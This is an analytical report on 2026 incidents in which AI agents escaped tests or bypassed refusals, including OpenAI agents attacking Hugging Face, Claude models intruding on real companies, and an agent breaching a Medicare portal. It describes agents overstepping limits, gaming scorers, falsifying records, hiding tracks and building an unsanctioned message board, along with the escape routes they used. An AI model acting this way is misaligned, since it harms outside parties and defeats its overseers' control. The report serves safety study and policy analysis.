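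The training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time from there and was rewarded too.

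OpenAI reviewed its records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. In that run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where agents did better by working together.

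Anthropic's experiments had left open whether rewarding cheating had contributed to any real incident. OpenAI's records make it plausible that training contributed to this one, though the behavior that spread was mostly more cheating. The records show a trend during training, which can't establish what the model would have done without those rewards.

### Answers to the test, or clues about the scorer

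In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI presented the attack as a search for secret information that the models could use to cheat. Its technical report gives much the same explanation and describes the incident as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal.

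Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags for their tasks, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed that the scorer would also review their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

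The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list each agent's apparent motives, allowing several per agent.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
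| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60% of these agents as motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30% by solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check the results carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. A record of an earlier attempt might contain an answer and also show how the scorer had marked it, so the two accounts differ less than they first appear to.

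The difference still matters for prevention. If the agents only wanted answers, a developer could keep the answers somewhere safer, but that would not have removed their main motive if they wanted to understand the scorer so that they could deceive it.

OpenAI's claim that the combination was rare is hard to accept. In its report, OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem and says that, at the scale of its training, ensuring that every task can be solved as intended is difficult. It had also deliberately trained the model to persist. Message boards kept appearing, too. One formed in May, while agents were doing ordinary office and science tasks, and in July agents started two more about five hours apart. The agent that started the second of these, which became the main board, did not know about the first.

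### How far to trust the two accounts

OpenAI was investigating itself, though it hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was more independent but had a narrow scope. OpenAI set its dates, 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't run the research model, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI is the only source for the 93% figure, the 100-fold reduction and the trends in training.

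OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

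The most unusual limitation is that AI did much of the analysis. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so much of the reading was done by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified, apparently in small tests.

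The number of messages comes from a copy of the board, and OpenAI gives a similar account of the main events. Claims about the agents' motives are much less certain because they depend on one AI model's interpretation of what other models wrote.

### A failure of governance or a warning about misalignment

Several commentators focused on what OpenAI had done wrong. OODA Loop's *What Happened* relays a critique of the company's "irresponsible decisions, and ignorance" before the attack. The critic stresses that models in training created a message board for sharing ways to hack and cheat, and that they couldn't be excused as taking a cybersecurity test. The critic adds that OpenAI then trained them on that basis.

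According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. The article describes its lessons, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and keeping track of logins, as "older than the headline". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and asked for $100 million worth of computing to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

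Others thought that the incident revealed more about AI than about one company. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) connected it with safety researchers' years of warnings. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack, and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. The columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Marcus combines the two readings in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He expects more incidents like this, and he blames an industry that deals with problems after they appear instead of planning for them.

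These readings answer different questions. Poor governance explains why the agents had the opportunity and why nobody stopped them, but not why hundreds of them attacked another company after recognising that this was outside their task. The critique in OODA Loop supports both readings, because if the message board first appeared in ordinary training, OpenAI had more time to act and the behaviour was less specific to hacking tests.

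The incident partly matches the argument from instrumental convergence, in which Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that AI systems would pursue resources. The agents collected logins, computers and internet access, often without a clear idea of how these would help. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

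Their prediction that agents would try to preserve themselves held up less well. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. One agreed to an experiment after another agent told it to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Bostrom's point about copies of software agents allows for such sacrifices, but an agent that cared only about its own score would be less likely to make them. They fit better with OpenAI's explanation that training had made cooperation a habit.

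In Thorstad's terms, the evidence shows goal pursuit but doesn't support the most alarming interpretation, catastrophic goal pursuit. The agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues found that they mostly tried to deceive automated scorers and security checks, and only rarely people, and OpenAI reports the same. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents waited.

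### Correcting one mistake at a time

OpenAI corrected one of these mistakes before the attack, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on the question. It removed the shared login from new work on 5 and 6 July and blocked the flaws it had found. This seemed to help at first, because three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But by 8 July the agents had found another way online, and they rebuilt the message board using only the permissions they needed to install software, which is what we would expect if the risk is a property of the systems.

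It wasn't a clean test, however. OpenAI had closed particular gaps but kept Artifactory, a shared program that stood between the agents and the internet. It cut Artifactory off from the research sandboxes only after the attack. If it had done so in early July, the agents would have needed a way out that didn't go through Artifactory, and there might not have been one. The research model had also trained during the weeks when message boards and forbidden internet access were available, so it may have learned to look for them.

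Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented this attack, since nearly all the tasks on the board were ones that no model had solved. OpenAI could have foreseen this, because ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. But it is often hard to tell an impossible task from one that is just too hard for current models, and dropping every unsolved task would also remove the ones that best show when models have improved. It would also have fixed only one test, and agents had already reacted to impossible tasks in the same way in May. It might be better to let agents report that a task can't be done, which helped in the experiments with forbidden shortcuts.

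Telling the agents how the scorer really worked might also have prevented the attack. They would have had little reason to investigate the scorer and could have submitted the flags they had worked out. But OpenAI would then have recorded high scores for a model that had cheated.

Keeping the full safeguards on might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the work as unsafe, but they would also have blocked the test itself. However, OpenAI could probably have kept the production instruction to leave other systems alone and still measured what it wanted to, because that instruction need not stop an agent from attacking its assigned target.

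Agents joined largely because others were already taking part, so the number of attackers wouldn't necessarily have fallen in proportion to the 100-fold reduction, from 700 to 7. With far fewer agents willing to start, the board might never have grown. But a single agent found the Hugging Face logins and passed them on, so even a few could have done harm.

Stopping the run on 27 June would not have been enough by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on 7 July, after the rebuild. A bigger problem was that the staff on call had learned about the message board, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp its importance when the crash came a week later. If they had, they could have treated the crash as a problem with the agents. Instead, OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker and restarted the tests the next day.

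A longer pause would have prevented the July attack whatever caused the agents' behaviour. This is the strongest argument for calling the incident a governance failure. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But neither a pause nor an alert would have changed what the agents were inclined to do when the tests resumed.

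Only a correction to the training could have done that. If OpenAI had stopped rewarding agents for going out of bounds, the research model would presumably have done so less often. But reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model has already tried, so at least some of the probing must have come before the reward. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI trained all three models, so they may share the same fault, and its report describes no comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

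It is also uncertain whether the rewards were a mistake that careful people would have avoided. OpenAI says it is hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts in training, because it sometimes wants an agent to find a clever shortcut. Yet its agents had often openly stated in their written reasoning that they planned to cheat. The company already monitored such reasoning, but it focused on agents doing internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs like these. It could therefore have caught much of the cheating during training with methods it already had. It would then have had to train the habit away without losing the persistence it had set out to build.

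## Other unauthorised intrusions by AI agents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Within about two months, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Australian government had all reported other intrusions by AI agents. Faulty tests seem to explain much of what happened in some of these cases, but one occurred when nobody was testing an agent's hacking skills.

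### Tests that should have been offline

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The review had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

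A contractor, Irregular, had built all four tests. In each, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection live. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic had left out the filters that block cyberattacks in its products, as testers usually do, but the models kept their safety training.

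In one test, the fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the data on its intended target, and in four runs it found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It wrote in its reasoning that the site and its users were real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data, deleted an account and stopped only when it lost access.

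Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The package ran on fifteen outside systems, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. Mythos 5 used one company's login details to get into that company's database, and was preparing another package when its time ran out.

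The other two cases involved further mistakes in the test. An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested whether it was on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica, and broke into a company's systems. It stopped when it recognised the company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times. Meanwhile, it broke into an outsider's computer, which it almost always described as part of the exercise, and continued until it used up its budget.

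In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). Good evidence supports this view. Anthropic still believes that none of the intrusions would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. When it re-ran the research model with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty, the model always gave up within four steps of losing its target. A competent tester could have thought of this simple precaution in advance.

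### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In September, Anthropic withdrew the July conclusion, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own situation. Its researchers had since re-run the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw to test whether they would act differently.

Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet when it saw the evidence out of context. Separate copies of the model, shown one result at a time, judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. Stronger evidence affected its statements more than its actions. In re-runs from just before it committed to the PyPI plan, such evidence raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. Only telling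 it outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs.

For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than whether the target was real.

| What the researchers added | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
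| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These results make the missing limits in Anthropic's instructions look like a serious omission. A reminder to touch only the named systems also stopped Mythos 5 at once in 90% of re-runs, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The incident lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule given at the start might have lost its effect. But it might have worked better than a late reminder, because Mythos 5 would not yet have chosen a plan that depended on breaking it.

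In the July account, Anthropic took some comfort from the research model's decision to stop, because that model was the newest of the three. But when the researchers re-ran the model from just before that decision, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls *biased reasoning*, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it now says it was a mistake to leave one kind of exercise out of Mythos 5's training. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and its safety scores were only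 slightly worse. In a later experiment, a model trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5, on a scale where 10 is worst.

So a human mistake may explain the model's conduct as well as the open connection, though a much less ordinary mistake than a wrong network setting. Anthropic chose to drop the exercises after testing both versions, and the difference was within the variation it had seen between earlier training runs. A more cautious company might still have kept them, since a slightly reckless model is more worrying than a slightly lazy one.

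Better training has not removed the behaviour either. In simulated hacking tests with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Of the newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The tests used an automated auditor to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would give. The newer models did harm only in runs where their output had correctly described the environment as simulated.

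### Tests that were deliberately online

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters to test the limits of what the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July, it had seven models make a total of 122 attempts to break into two simulated networks. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour.

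AISI later found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across 10 runs. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

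AISI blames several of its own decisions. It had accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider soon enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This resembles the impossible tasks in the Hugging Face case, but AISI says the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs an agent acted the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

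The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, calls it uncertain whether the agents knew that they were dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says that Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches. The agent covered its tracks, which suggests that it expected somebody to object, but it might have done the same if it took the volunteer for a character in the exercise.

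AI agents misbehaved in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%, but this rate can't be generalised to all AI agents because it depends heavily on which models AISI tested. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used messages, accounts and other material that one agent had left online. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are even less suitable than the 10 runs for calculating a rate.

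A bigger problem is that deployed products work under different conditions. These agents were told to break into something difficult, and the filters that would normally stop them were off. OpenAI makes the same point about its own model's part in the tests. A business therefore can't use the figure to estimate how often an agent would attack someone while preparing its accounts. The tests do show that agents can sustain this kind of deception without anyone asking them to.

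### The Medicare statistics portal

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal had a much more ordinary task, looking up public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, when the site refused it some information, it found a way around the blocks. It reached public and non-public files, though OpenAI says it saw only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The Australian government found no sign that the agent had obtained patients' records.

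This happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. Ministers initially said that the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal, but documents released in November suggest otherwise for one of them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent therefore seems to have tried to get around a restriction more than once that day.

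OpenAI described the work as an internal evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. But poor isolation can't explain the intrusion, because the agent had to visit other people's websites to look up public figures. It couldn't have done this on an isolated network, as a hacking test can.

Other human omissions partly explain the intrusion. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Those safeguards might have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI later found that its production set-up made agents far less likely to attack outside systems. The portal was also an old system with a security flaw, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. If nobody had told the agent to treat a refusal as final, that was another omission, although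 few human researchers would need that instruction.

Monitoring failed at both OpenAI and the Australian government. OpenAI did not record the incident until August, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators are examining why. Better monitoring might have stopped the agent partway through. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, rightly criticised the late email, but the delay in notification played no part in causing the intrusion.

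This intrusion might well not have happened if the safeguards had been on and the portal's flaw had been fixed. But the agent would still have treated a refusal as an obstacle, and other sites have flaws too. A serious case found among billions of runs is consistent with agents doing this very rarely, especially since most of those agents presumably met few refusals.

Anthropic studied how agents respond to such barriers outside hacking tests by giving models simulated software and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking a boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. The behaviour isn't limited to hacking tasks, but the Mythos 5.1 result suggests that training can greatly reduce it, at least in simulations, even in a highly capable model.

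### What the recurrence shows

| Agent | Purpose of the task | Human mistakes named | Awareness of the boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking test | Live connection, no stated limits | Knew the company was real but assumed it was included | Took data and deleted an account; stopped when it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hacking test | Live connection, no stated limits | Explained away signs that the internet was real | Reached a security company's database; ran out of time |
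| Anthropic's research model | Hacking test | Live connection, no stated limits, target that switched off | Thought the internet was a replica, then recognised a real company | Broke into one company, then stopped by itself |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking test | Live connection, no stated limits, broken exit command | Rarely considered that the target might be an outsider | Read one person's data; ran out of budget |
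| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Hacking test | Outdated decision on internet access, no live monitoring, some faulty instructions | Uncertain | No known harm; AISI ended the runs |
| OpenAI's research agent | Medicine spending figures | Missing safeguards, insecure portal | Met refusals and went around them | Read non-public files; nobody noticed until August |

The organisations made different mistakes, so correcting one would not have corrected the others. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about a connection, AISI relied on an old decision, and OpenAI sent out an agent without its usual safeguards. The agents nevertheless behaved in much the same way, continuing into outsiders' systems to finish a task. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Similar behaviour after different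 mistakes is what one would expect if the risk is a property of the systems themselves.

However, the cases are less independent than they look in a list. All four of Anthropic's tests came from one contractor and had the same misconfiguration, so they are closer to one human mistake than to four. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular also found a case involving an OpenAI model. If several developers buy similar tests from the same few companies, they can all end up with the same weakness.

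Mythos 5 misbehaved in tests built by two different organisations, so the tests alone are unlikely to explain its conduct. But the problem may be partly specific to this model, which Anthropic's later evaluations found unusually willing to take harmful actions. If the training decision Anthropic regrets turned out to be the main reason for that willingness, the case would fit the design-error view better.

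These six cases involved models from only two developers. The Mitiga executive's count of roughly 30 disclosures also includes Google and Meta, but a count can't show what Google's and Meta's agents had been told, whether they noticed that a target was real, or whether they stopped.

Shared training methods are harder to rule out than shared contractors. Anthropic tested eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating in training makes such attacks more likely, though the test only approximates the comparison missing from OpenAI's report. If both companies have accidentally rewarded cheating, that shared mistake could explain why their agents behave alike. The view that the risk is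 a property of the systems would then depend on whether careful developers could have avoided the mistake, which both companies describe as difficult.

The published cases are also only those that somebody looked for, found and chose to disclose. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. In another case, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had discovered it and shut it down. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI later said that it considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

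In August, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Later disclosures have made a pattern more plausible, but they haven't shown how common the behaviour is. Anthropic's first review found 6 affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found 10 out of 122, or about 1 in 12. Much of that gap may come from which runs each organisation counted. Anthropic included every run that might have reached the internet, while AISI had given all its agents internet access. METR's independent review of the Anthropic cases may help, because METR can examine transcripts from outside the incidents and question employees about confidential information.

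## Safety measures that follow from each view

Developers have to guard against the next intrusion before anyone knows how common this behaviour is, and every measure they choose rests on an assumption about its cause. A company that seals its test network assumes the agent did harm because someone had left a way out, while one that retrains the agent assumes it would have kept looking for a way out if there had been none.

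### Closing the gaps

The design-error view leads first to ordinary security measures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises operators to give an agent only the access its task requires and to restrict which outside systems it can reach. It also advises them to limit agents' communication to intended channels and to state the limits of the task in the instructions.

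These measures depend on different assumptions. Limiting access requires almost no assumption about the cause. An agent that can't open a shared folder can't use a password stored there, whether it goes looking because of a careless manager, a thief or its own search for a solution. Written limits work only if the agent respects the rules it knows about, which most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not. A sealed test environment works only if people can find the ways out before the agent does.

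That is hard to guarantee. OpenAI points out that its systems change quickly, and that several changes over days or weeks can each look harmless but together open a security gap. It plans to have its own models regularly attack its research systems to find such gaps. The agencies sensibly add that AI should be used for this work only where an agent that strayed outside its task couldn't harm critical systems.

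Repairing broken tasks makes sense as a safety measure if agents misbehave because they have no proper way to finish. One of six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September fits this explanation well. According to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, agents working together on a spreadsheet couldn't open one another's files because of a faulty set-up, so they uploaded the spreadsheet to a public website. OpenAI repaired the set-up and later turned off live internet access during training. The repair removed the reason for that upload, while turning off internet access would also stop agents from uploading files for other reasons.

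### Liability without proof of carelessness

Liability gives a company a financial reason to find its own mistakes. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, lists parties who might be liable after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. They include a developer with inadequate safeguards, a tester with an insecure environment, a host with weak controls, and anyone who left systems or passwords exposed.

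A negligence claim depends largely on whether the defendant took reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that the agencies' practices, though voluntary, will become the benchmark for reasonable care. The agencies tell operators to expect AI agents to exploit misconfigurations, so a company that ignored the practices could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the risk.

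The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), like the 1985 directive it replaces, does not require victims to prove carelessness. The revision explicitly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The EU adopted it in October 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. A directive generally needs national legislation before one private party can rely on it against another, so a victim's position also depends on whether their country met the deadline.

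Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity, and the effect of any ability to keep learning or gain new features after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. That defence fails if the defect came from software or updates under their control, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update.

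Suppose a household assistant adapts to a family for a year and then deletes their photographs to free up space. The family would have to show that people are entitled to expect an assistant not to do this and that the deletion caused their loss, but they would not have to identify the training error behind it. If technical complexity made this excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume the defect or the causal link, provided the family had shown that it was likely.

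One defence against liability depends on the same question as the dispute between the two views. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although national law may restrict this defence. A developer might argue that no known test would have revealed how its agent would behave. This argument looks weak for reward hacking, which OpenAI says is present in all of today's most advanced language models.

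The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face. It compensates people, not companies, for injury and for certain losses of property and data, and the main attacker was a prototype that OpenAI never put on the market. A company in Hugging Face's position would need to rely on other law, such as negligence.

Liability fits the design-error view because it relies on a company with enough at stake to find and fix its mistakes. If nobody knows how to correct the behaviour, liability can still compensate victims. It also makes releasing the product more expensive, so a company might delay it or limit what it can do.

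### Changing and testing the model's tendencies

On the system-property view, developers should expect agents to keep looking for gaps and should try to weaken that tendency. OpenAI plans to add more examples of safe conduct to pre-training, including some about harm to outsiders, and to use additional reward models during reinforcement learning to discourage misaligned behaviour. It also plans to set thresholds for how serious misconduct must be before staff contain the model, change its training midway or fix the problem before the next run. Developers can also permit cheating during training, which limited the spread of misconduct in Anthropic's experiments.

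If an automated grader could read a model's reasoning and penalised the model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to hide the plan and still cheat. OpenAI therefore recommends that graders not see this reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This keeps the reasoning useful to the people and programs that monitor the model.

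Concealment has already appeared in training. Agents on long tasks write summaries so that a later instance of the model can continue the work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that some of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or invent missing data. According to Mediafax, this happened in 2.15% of the summaries that OpenAI monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold difference suggests that the tendency is not fixed, although the figures don't show what reduced it.

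Developers also need to test a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI now plans to run such tests throughout a model's life, including on models it uses only internally. The results may not predict a model's behaviour elsewhere if it can detect that it is being tested.

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives an example from simulated evolution. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made his digital organisms reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted. This happened because the test favoured organisms that behaved differently during it, not because they planned to deceive him. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set a level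 at which they must stop.

### When harm comes before release

Korzekwa's main argument is that even a reliable safety test before release could come too late, because an advanced AI system might do serious harm while its developers are still training or testing it. This is a problem for what he calls the product safety model, in which a company builds something, checks whether it is safe, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. That model is reasonable for a car, because a faulty brake line is little danger to the public until the car is on the road.

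He made this argument more than three years before OpenAI's unreleased prototype attacked another company during a routine test. The attack is strong evidence for his point about timing, though it did far less damage than the catastrophes he had in mind. He also accepted that rules like those for product safety might be useful as part of a wider set of policies.

Safety engineers reply that nobody can judge a system's safety without knowing how people will use it. McDermid and colleagues compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. It needs limits on how hard it can press against frail people in the care home, while the most important precaution in the factory may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff approach. They also describe an electric motor that might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and say that analysing every possible use is harder than analysing one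 actual vehicle.

The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because a training or testing environment is also a context of use. The people at risk there are the outsiders whose systems an agent might reach. An engineer who treated the July test itself as a hazardous operation would have asked what the agents could reach through Artifactory.

Traditional engineering also covers some hazards that do not involve a fault. Car makers examine the *safety of the intended function*, or whether a system is safe when it works as designed. Engineers could ask the same about an AI agent that is rewarded for persistence and then persists. But an agent can also leave its test environment and operate somewhere that nobody has assessed.

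### Safety cases and withheld models

A *safety case* sets out the argument that a system is safe so that others can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to deploy.

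OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026 covered externally deployed models, and internal ones only in some cases. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

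McDermid and colleagues describe three arguments that a safety case for AI might use: the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting (*inability*), existing safeguards prevent such an outcome (*control*), or the model could cause a catastrophe but will behave well (*trustworthiness*). OpenAI has hardly been able to use an inability argument about hacking for its strongest models since July. Secure environments support a control argument, which suits the design-error view, while changes to training are an attempt to support a trustworthiness argument.

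A safety case for the summer's hacking tests would presumably have claimed that the agents could not reach the internet or one another. The alarm on 27 June led staff to evidence against that claim. If OpenAI had allowed the run to continue only while its safety case held, that evidence would have been a reason to stop. A company could still write itself a safety case that is easy to meet. In traditional safety engineering, developers do much of the analysis, but the outside scrutiny is more independent when the potential harm is greater.

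When a developer can't make a convincing case, it can wait. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has paused internal training and held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

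Withholding a model suits the system-property view, because a company that knew of a simple mistake could correct it and release the model. But withholding a model protects people only from the dangers of releasing it. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for the public, so withholding it from customers would not have prevented the attack. Reducing the danger from models inside the company requires pausing their training or use, or isolating them much more strictly. OpenAI now thinks the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access.

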